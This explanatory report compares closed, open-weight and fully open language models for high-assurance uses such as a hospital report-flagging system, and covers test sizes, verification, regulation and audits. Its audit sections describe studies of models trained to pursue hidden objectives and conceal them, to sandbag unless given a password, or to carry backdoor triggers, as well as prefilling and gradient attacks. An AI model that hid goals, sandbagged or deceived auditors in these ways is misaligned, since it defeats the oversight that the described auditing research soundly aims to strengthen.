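# Closed and open-weight language models for high-assurance use: auditing, fine-tuning and what opacity costs research

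## Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A large language model is a computer program that takes text as input and extends it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next and picks one. The model's architecture sets the order of the calculations, and its weights are the numbers used in them. Developers set the weights by training, in which they run the program on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading its weights.

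Once training ends, a model's weights are a file, and the developer decides who gets a copy. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so others can use the model only through the developer's service. An open-weight model has weights that others can download and run, but it usually comes without its training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, and either the training data or a full account of it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), an advocacy piece that usefully describes this range, places Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT at the closed end.

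A copy of a model's weights is of little use without the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single graphics processor. A model with 27 billion weights would need about a hundredth of that.

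### Using, dating and altering a model

Most organisations that build on a closed model use its API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the maker's servers and get text back. They pay by the token. The base price for Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that Anthropic released in September 2026, was $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million tokens received, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

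Providers often replace their models, which is inconvenient for customers who have just finished testing one. Many therefore offer snapshots, which are dated versions that they say will not change while available. The provider decides how long a snapshot stays available. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and has since released two successors. Its documentation page *Claude Fable 5* now lists the model as "legacy", with retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model has no retirement date, though someone has to keep it running.

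Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights, or adds new ones, to suit a task. It takes far less data and computing than training from scratch because the model can already handle language and needs to learn only the task. Companies build on open-weight models this way. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that the Chinese display maker BOE combined domestic open models with its own production-line data to make a model for its factories. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that developers have derived more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

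### From chat app to full release

A chat app such as ChatGPT gives a person the least access to a model. The user exchanges messages with a product that combines the model with instructions and filters the user does not see. An API gives the customer more control over the input and lets a program send thousands of test questions overnight. Anthropic's current general model, described on the company's page *Claude Fable 5.2*, is closed in this sense. Customers can use it heavily and still know little about how it was built. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the earlier Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

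Some makers of closed models give selected outsiders more access than ordinary customers get, without publishing the weights. This is called structured access, and it takes very different forms. Axios reported that when Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available, it kept a companion model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. In the previous version, only Fable had safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests. Access to a less restricted model does not by itself let a partner inspect the model's internals. Other schemes could let an outside examiner run analyses on the weights without receiving a copy.

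Developers of open-weight models release the weights for others to download. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own app and API in October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode reported their release on 5 November. Until the weights were out, outsiders had no more access to Kimi K3.1 Pro than to a closed model. Other recent open-weight models include Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI, cited in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

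An organisation can use an open-weight model without running it. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, distinguishes self-hosting from managed inference, in which another company runs the model on its own machines and sells access. Customers of a managed host send text over an API, much as customers of a closed model do, and must find out from the host which model file is running and with what settings. Unlike customers of a closed model, they can also download the same weights and test them on their own machines, or move to another host.

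Fully open models are rarer and smaller. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the best-known family, Olmo. Its Olmo 3 models have 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and come with their full training data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. The larger model is roughly one ninetieth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 added five smaller models for research, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with 1,707 checkpoints. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the first and longest stage of training the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors, so a university laboratory could repeat it.

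### Open weights are not open source

Newspapers and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". People's Daily does so, but explains that for AI the phrase mainly refers to open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free, without asking permission, to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

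Few prominent models meet that standard. When volunteers tried out the definition, Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their legal terms. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* makes clear that these were trial runs, not certifications. More recently, Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information the definition requires.

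The definition does not require developers to publish all their training data, though some critics think it should. The Open Source Initiative replies that such a rule would shut open-source AI out of fields like medicine, where the law often forbids passing data on. The definition's requirements instead depend on what the developer may do with the data. Developers must share any data that anyone may reshare, and say where to get data that is public or on sale. If data cannot lawfully be shared, as with patient records, they must describe it thoroughly enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

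A buyer can have a model's weights and still lack permission for the intended use. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence, which the model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists under the model's name. Such custom licences are common, and Cooley warns that they may limit commercial use, cap volume, require attribution or forbid using the outputs to train a competing model.

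Open weights do not reveal the training data. The weights are numbers produced by training on trillions of tokens, and no known procedure can recover a list of sources from them. A model sometimes repeats a passage it has memorised, which proves that the passage was in the training data but reveals almost nothing about the rest. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model therefore cannot look up how many radiology reports the training data contained, which languages they were in, or whether the data included the public test the hospital plans to use.

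With a fully open model, researchers can check how training data affects what the model learns. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes researchers who inserted new information into Olmo's training data and then followed, checkpoint by checkpoint, how the model memorised or forgot it. The organisation campaigns for open source, but the example holds up because the experiment requires both the training data and the checkpoints.

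### Three kinds of access

Model auditors have their own terms for what they can see of a model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took some of these terms from software testing and added one of their own.

Black-box access lets an examiner only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets an examiner inspect and alter a model's weights and internal computations. The examiner can then record activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input, and can fine-tune the model to see what changes. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between. For example, some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, which show how close the model came to a different answer.

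Outside-the-box access is access to information about how a model was made: training data, methods, code, and the results of the developer's internal tests. It is independent of the other kinds of access. An auditor might read the test results without ever using the model, and someone who has downloaded all of a model's weights might know nothing about its training. Usage varies a little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), another paper on auditing, counts the source code and training procedure as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count them as outside-the-box. Neither paper includes the training data in white-box access.

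| Form of release | Example | Send queries | Examine and alter weights | See how it was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | ChatGPT | By hand | No | What the maker publishes |
| API | Claude Fable 5.2 | By program | No | What the maker publishes |
| Structured access | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes | Only if the terms allow | Only if the terms allow |
| Open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | What the maker publishes |
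| Fully open | Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### High assurance, and a hospital

For most purposes, users don't need to think about how much access they have to a model's internals. Someone who asks a model to draft a letter can judge it by using it, and a bad draft wastes only a few minutes. They read the draft, fix what is wrong and stop using the model if it takes more time than it saves.

In a high-assurance application, someone must show with evidence that serious failures are rare enough before anyone relies on the system. Testing before use only makes sense if the system then stays the same, since results for one version may not hold for the next. Some changes are unavoidable, so the operator also needs a record of them that shows which version produced a given output. When the system fails, someone has to explain why, so that they can judge whether the failure is likely to recur.

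Casper and colleagues note that New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and that people in the European Union who are harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. They also cite guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that an explanation should reflect the system's actual process, so a plausible story composed afterwards would not be enough.

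A hypothetical hospital handles 200,000 radiology reports a year. A radiologist examines each scan and writes a report, which then joins a queue. In this example, 5% of the reports (10,000 a year, or about 27 a day) describe a critical finding, such as bleeding in the brain, that the treating doctor must hear about at once. The hospital wants a language model to read every report and flag these. It will accept missing at most one in 1,000 critical findings, or 10 a year.

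The hospital measures misses as a share of critical findings rather than all reports, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 95% of reports correctly yet miss all 10,000 critical ones. The limit on misses does not cover false alarms, which take up staff time and, if there are enough of them, lead people to ignore the flag.

This hospital could in principle use any form of release in the table. If it sent the reports to a closed model's API, patient text would leave the building and the provider would run the system. If it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the text would stay in-house, but the hospital would have to handle security, maintenance and monitoring itself. It could do the same with a smaller, fully open model and also read the training data. The limit of 10 missed findings a year is the same in each case.

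## Turning a reliability requirement into evidence

Staff can test whether a model meets the hospital's limit of one missed critical finding in 1,000 by running it on past reports known to describe critical findings and counting the misses. The number of reports they need depends on the limit and on how much risk the hospital will accept of approving a model whose true miss rate is above it.

### How many tests

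Let p be the model's true miss rate, the share of critical reports it would miss over an endless run. The model gets any one critical report right with probability 1 − p and, if the cases are independent, gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 100 reports without a miss, so a clean run of 100 is very weak evidence.

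The hospital wants a run so long that a model at the limit would rarely survive it. By convention, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, the numerator is −2.9957 and the denominator is −0.0010005, so n must be at least 2,994.2. The hospital therefore needs 2,995 critical reports with no miss. For small p, n is close to 3/p.

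Statisticians call this 95% confidence, which means that a model at or beyond the limit would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It does not mean, as people often think, that the model has a 95% chance of being good enough. To cut the chance of passing an inadequate model to at most one in 100, a hospital would need 4,603 reports.

The zero-miss test can also reject good models. A model that misses only 1 in 3,000, three times better than the hospital requires, would fail more often than not. Staff can address this with a longer test that allows a few misses. The calculation is the same, except that they add up the probabilities of zero misses, one miss and so on up to the number allowed, and find the n at which the total falls to 5%.

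| Misses allowed | Critical reports needed | Chance of passing if the model misses 1 in 3,000 | Chance of passing if it misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 53% | 92% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 74% | 99% |

Staff have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for no misses, see one, and then extend the test to 4,740 reports, a bad model gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises above 5%.

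With 10,000 critical findings a year, the hospital produces 2,995 in about three and a half months and 7,750 in a little over nine. If the limit were one miss in a million, the same formula would give about three million critical reports, which would take the hospital 300 years to produce. Pooling records from many hospitals would help, but testing alone will usually not be enough for failure rates that low.

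### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every report as independent, but real reports come in clusters. Suppose the 2,995 reports came from about 600 patients with five reports each, and the model tended to get all of a patient's reports right or all of them wrong. The hospital would then have closer to 600 independent cases, and 600 cases without an error support a limit on the error rate of only about 1 in 200. Reports by one radiologist who uses unusual phrasing can cluster in the same way. Running the same report through the model five times does not produce five independent cases either.

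The test reports must also resemble those the model will process in use. A public test set may contain only clear-cut examples, and the model may have been trained on it. The hospital's own past reports are better if staff sample them properly. If they collect only the findings that someone phoned through at the time, they will leave out those that people overlooked, which are probably the hardest for the model too. To get a fair sample, people must read about 60,000 ordinary reports to find the 2,995 critical ones. Even a fair sample provides little evidence about rare conditions. If a certain diagnosis makes up 2% of critical findings, about 60 of the test reports will contain it, and finding all 60 is consistent with a miss rate of nearly 1 in 20 for that diagnosis.

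Finally, the result holds only for the model version, instructions and settings that staff tested. Even if these stay the same, a new scanner or reporting template can change the reports and make last year's sample unrepresentative.

The hospital needs 2,995 reports whether the model is closed or open-weight, and it can run them through either kind. At the price of Claude Fable 5.1, sending that many reports of 500 tokens each would cost about $15, plus the output. The main expense is paying people to read 60,000 reports, which costs the same for every model.

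Openness therefore matters for what such a test cannot show. A clean run does not show whether the model would fail on a phrase that was not in the test, including one that somebody planted in the training data to trigger a failure. It also does not show why the model succeeded, so the hospital cannot tell whether the model will keep succeeding when the reports change. Finally, it cannot establish that the failure rate is as low as one in a million.

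### What formal verification can prove

A test checks only a sample of the possible inputs. Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that the output has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

One simple method is to pass ranges of numbers through the network instead of exact inputs. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y and replaces any negative result with zero, and that x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Its output must lie between 0 and 2. A verifier repeats this step for every neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the final output. If every value in that range is acceptable, the proof is complete.

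The ranges this method produces are too wide because it treats a neuron's inputs as unrelated even when they have a common source. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, the method gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. After many layers, the range may be too wide to prove anything. Stronger verifiers split the problem into two cases, according to whether a given neuron outputs zero, and bound each case separately. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations. Good software can rule out most of them in bulk, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

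This works well on small networks with a clearly defined task. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. For example, they proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove only that no tiny change to the pixels of one picture will alter its label. Researchers have also verified small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) against slight changes to a word or two of a sentence.

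A proof about a whole language model is much further off. The largest models have trillions of weights, and their layers multiply computed quantities by one another, which loosens the ranges faster than simple sums do. Models also generate answers token by token, so a proof about a long answer has to cover every sequence of tokens the model might produce.

Even with faster computers, the hospital could not prove that the model meets its requirement, because nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the reports that describe a critical finding. If someone could, the hospital would use the formula instead of a language model. By contrast, the condition "if another aircraft is near and to the left" translates into ranges for five numbers. The hospital could still prove narrower properties, such as that swapping one listed synonym for another never changes the verdict on a given report.

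Regulators expect formal methods for some tasks. In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers converting a trained model to run on aircraft hardware, for instance by changing the number format. Applicants should verify that the conversion has not harmed the properties they rely on, and EASA expects this to require specific techniques such as formal methods. This verification compares two versions of one model, which is easier than proving that the model is correct.

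A verifier needs the model's weights, so the buyer of a closed model cannot run a verifier on it. This currently makes little difference for a large language model, because verifiers cannot produce a useful proof about one. It would matter if the hospital were choosing a small, purpose-built classifier.

### Checking each output

The usual alternative to proving that a model is reliable is to check its outputs. Mathematicians who use language models can have them write proofs in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check works the same way whether the model that wrote the proof was open, closed or badly trained. The mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

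EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need qualification (formal approval of the tool itself) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Otherwise, if people rely on an output in a safety-related activity, the tool should be qualified to a level that fits the risk.

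When a model's outputs are checked fully and independently, a bad output wastes time but does little other harm. The buyer then mainly needs evidence about the checker and has much less reason to care whether the model is open. When the check is partial, the model's own reliability still matters for whatever the check leaves out.

The hospital can check only for false alarms this way. A nurse can read a flagged report and dismiss a false alarm in a minute. But missed findings are among the roughly 190,000 reports a year that the model does not flag, and finding them would mean reading all of those reports, which is the job the hospital wanted to hand over. If the model quotes the sentence behind each flag, a simple program can confirm that the quotation is in the report, but this does not help find sentences the model missed.

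A second detector can catch some of the findings the model misses. The hospital could run a plain word-search program alongside the model and alert the doctor if either one raises a flag. If each missed 2% of critical findings and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same one 0.04% of the time, or 1 in 2,500, which is well within the limit. But oddly worded reports are hard for both. If the word search also missed half of the reports that the model missed, the pair would miss 1 in 100, ten times the limit. The hospital should therefore test the pair as one system, on the same 2,995 reports, rather than multiply the two miss rates. A second language model would add less protection than its own miss rate suggests if it learned from much the same text as the first.

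People are imperfect checkers too. EASA warns in the same paper that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that having a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, training and the means to override. A nurse who has seen the model get 900 reports in a row right will probably read the next one less carefully.

### What the sector rules ask for

Regulators in three fields have published detailed expectations about evidence for models: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, EASA for aviation, and the US banking agencies for banking. They wrote mainly with smaller, purpose-built models in mind, and none has finished its rules for language models.

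**Medical devices.** A manufacturer that changes an approved device may need to make a new submission to the FDA. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative for devices that contain AI. The manufacturer submits a plan that sets out the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they may have. After the FDA has reviewed the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. The most demanding part of the plan covers method, which the December 2024 version of the guidance divided into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

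A company that sells a report-flagging device could plan to retrain its own model every quarter and release the update only if it passed a test like the one above. If the device ran on another company's closed model, the seller could make that promise about its own instructions and software, but it could not describe changes to the underlying model that the provider had not yet announced.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper changes no policy and is not draft guidance, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Under the main proposals, as described by the law firm Katten (2026), the FDA would set its expectations by how independently a device acts and how much is at stake clinically. It would also assess competence somewhat as medicine assesses trainee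 doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

The paper covers the risk of limited visibility into another company's underlying model, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. One proposed answer is a master file, through which the model's developer would voluntarily give the FDA information that the agency would keep confidential. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to drug capsules, whose makers can tell the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise any use of the model, and the device company would still have to show safety and effectiveness itself. Comments on the paper closed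 on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500.

**Aviation.** EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning leaves language models to later issues, but it has a section on ready-made models, whether bought or open source. EASA wants the applicant to assess whether the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions, performance, documentation and licence suit the new use. The applicant must also prepare its own test data, check how the model performs with noise and in unusual conditions, and control versions so results can be reproduced. For several objectives about how the model learned, the applicant may rely on the maker's documentation. If that falls short, the applicant has to meet the objectives some other way, which the buyer of a closed model would struggle to do.

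Under another objective, applicants should identify and deactivate the functions of a ready-made model that they will not use. This is hard to do with any language model, open or closed, because the same weights that let it read a radiology report also let it write poetry and computer code, and no one knows how to remove those abilities cleanly. A buyer can restrict the model's inputs and outputs, which may or may not satisfy an assessor.

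These objectives are not yet binding rules. EASA published its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March, that the agency had not yet published its replies, and that a second proposal would adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, extending it to more techniques and to systems that operate with no human present. According to an unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new text allows ready-made language models under strict limits on how critical the function may be, but applicants should check this interpretation against the original.

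For fifteen years, US banks used a 2011 letter on model risk, SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

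The guidance is still useful as a template because it explicitly covers models whose vendors withhold their code, data or method. Under its principles, a bank should still understand such a model's design and development data, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. Where theory is of little help in judging whether a model is sound, the agencies suggest that measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank can make such comparisons through an API, but it has to ask the vendor about the development data.

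The table sets out which of these demands a buyer can meet without the maker's help.

| Demand | Who asks for it | Closed model | Open-weight model on the buyer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on cases from the intended use | EASA, Federal Reserve | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor results in use | EASA, Federal Reserve | Yes | Yes |
| Keep and reproduce the exact version | EASA | No | Yes |
| Plan and test changes in advance | FDA | Only the buyer's own changes | Yes |
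| Deactivate unused functions | EASA | Only by restricting inputs and outputs | Not cleanly |
| Account for design and training data | EASA, Federal Reserve | No | Only as far as the maker publishes |

A fully open model would also let the buyer meet the last demand. With an FDA master file, the regulator would see that information, but the hospital using the device would not.

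## What an audit can find with each kind of access

If the hospital's model misses nothing in 2,995 critical reports, that is good evidence that it rarely misses findings in similar reports. It is much weaker evidence about faults that appear only in conditions the sample did not include, such as an unusual phrase or a rare kind of patient. An audit is a deliberate search for such faults, and the auditor's access limits how they can search.

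### Sampling behaviour

With black-box access, an auditor writes inputs and studies the outputs. A simple method is to change a single detail and see whether the answer changes. To check for age bias, the hospital could take reports about 80-year-olds, change the age to 30 and run both versions. If the verdicts match in all of 1,000 such pairs, the hospital can use the same arithmetic as for misses to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the change alters the verdict in fewer than about 0.3% of such reports.

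Other black-box methods try to draw out what a model has been trained to conceal. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets it continue. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model to keep a secret mostly affects its replies, so the secret may come out elsewhere. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested such methods in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, using models they had trained to keep three kinds of secret, including the user's gender. Prefilling worked best for all three, ahead of methods that read the models' internals.

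Prefilling and persona sampling count as black-box methods because they use only text, but the auditor must control the exact text the model receives. A standard chat API may not allow this, while anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it.

Black-box testing is poor at finding a backdoor, a planted fault that a particular trigger sets off. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences, and an auditor with no clue which one is right will almost certainly never try it.

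### Reading and altering the internals

With white-box access, the auditor can record activations and look for information in them. The simplest tool is a linear probe. The auditor collects texts of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest statements, and records the model's list of activations h for each text. A standard fitting procedure then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h + b high for one kind, in this case the dishonest statements, and low for the other. The probe can then score new text for dishonesty. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned some accidental difference between the two sets of examples.

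The auditor has to decide in advance what a probe will look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with almost every a equal to zero

People or another language model then label each direction, or "feature", by reading the texts in which it is most active. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that was active on both "African American" and "incarceration". When they strengthened it artificially, a technique called steering, the models produced problematic associations in text about Black patients. Using steering to reduce bias gave mixed results. They still think SAEs may reveal reliance on race better than a model's own account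 of its reasoning, and they advise against trusting such accounts in clinical use.

A newer tool produces sentences instead of scores. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes wrong, and they may mention phrases that were never in the text. Anthropic advises reading them for recurring themes and confirming any finding by other means (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

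White-box access also makes it easier to search for inputs that cause failures. An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the output. The auditor can then use the gradients to decide which words to try next. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on an open-weight model, then trying the results on the closed ones. Many of the inputs found this way are gibberish that no radiologist would write, but they can still expose a weakness.

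Finally, an auditor can fine-tune the model to bring out a hidden ability. If a model fails a task but does well after training on a single worked example, it probably had the skill already, because one example is too little to teach it. However, the auditor is now studying an altered model, and narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour well outside the task, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

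### Searching the training data

With outside-the-box access, an auditor can look for a fault's source before knowing how the fault appears in use. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and abusive material that earlier users had overlooked in widely used training sets. The hospital could search the training data for copies of its public test set or for planted radiology phrases. Internal test results would also show which weaknesses the developer had already looked for.

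An auditor cannot determine how a finished model behaves from its training data alone, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on other choices in training. An auditor who finds suspicious documents in the data must still test the model to see whether they affected its behavior.

### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send queries can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but a finite number of queries cannot rule out failures without further assumptions. The auditor also chooses which inputs to test based on ideas about what might go wrong. Commercial services often add filters to the model, and the auditor cannot tell whether the model or a filter blocked a bad answer. A developer that knows the test can correct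 the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, illustrates the difference between black-box and white-box access. A black-box auditor can collect conversations in which the model does not tailor its answers to a user's politics. A white-box auditor could check whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can, the model has no information about the user's politics to tailor its answers to. This would be stronger evidence than the conversations, but an auditor will seldom get it. A capable model is likely to represent a political view that the user has just stated, and if one classifier fails to find it, a better one might still succeed.

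In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue for black-box testing, which they compare to crash-testing a car. Training data, methods and architecture show how a developer built the system, but auditors have to test the finished model to learn what it does. Queries are cheap, disclose few trade secrets and can cover situations that have not yet arisen. Auditors can also use one standard test on different models and on each new version. Cen and Alur want every auditor to have at least black-box access, and they think its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. They concede that this access is not always enough, because it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

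The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both recommend that auditors run the finished model, and both acknowledge that some audits need more access. An auditor who has the weights can also run every black-box test. The remaining disputes are over how much the extra access helps, which researchers can measure, and whether models behave the same way in tests as in use.

### Auditing games

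Researchers measure how much access helps by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. The best-known test of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

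Four teams looked for the hidden objective, three with the weights and training data and one with only an API. Only the API team failed, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. This fits Casper's argument, but four teams are very few. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. That team also lacked both the weights and the data, so the game cannot show which mattered.

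Later work on the same model suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor, a language model with a set of tools, carry out the investigation. When it could search only the first-stage training data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Anthropic reports that auditors without any training data found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when they used natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% when they used other tools. Internal access therefore helped, but most attempts still failed. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is usually in the same position as these auditors, with the weights but no training data.

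In AuditBench, a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

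| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for each tool and returned all the results. With its help, all three black-box tools beat every white-box tool. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on those with the more effective training against confession. SAEs did help in some cases. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, they raised the auditor's success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though prefilling with a helper raised it to 15 in 16.

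One reason is that useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. In another case, SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the auditor never worked out that the model was writing answers that fitted only the test cases. A more skilled auditor might do better with the same tools. The experiment covers many more investigations than a game with human teams, but only one base model and one kind of auditor.

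AuditBench is thus evidence against white-box tools, but it still gives a buyer a reason to prefer open weights, because the three best tools all require control over the exact text the model receives. With an ordinary chat API, the hospital's auditor would be closer to the 35.5% in the first row of the table.

### When a model hides what it can do

The UK AI Security Institute studied a harder problem, sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. In the main game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two underperformed unless the input contained a kind of password. The other three were honest, though the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

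The blue team had the weights from the start, but for the first 160 person-hours it could not train the models. It relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and named Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, as the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the mistakes of a much smaller model, so its wrong answers looked natural. The blue team also thought it 95% likely that one of the honest models was sandbagging, though that model was a padded copy of a small model the team was using as a trusted reference.

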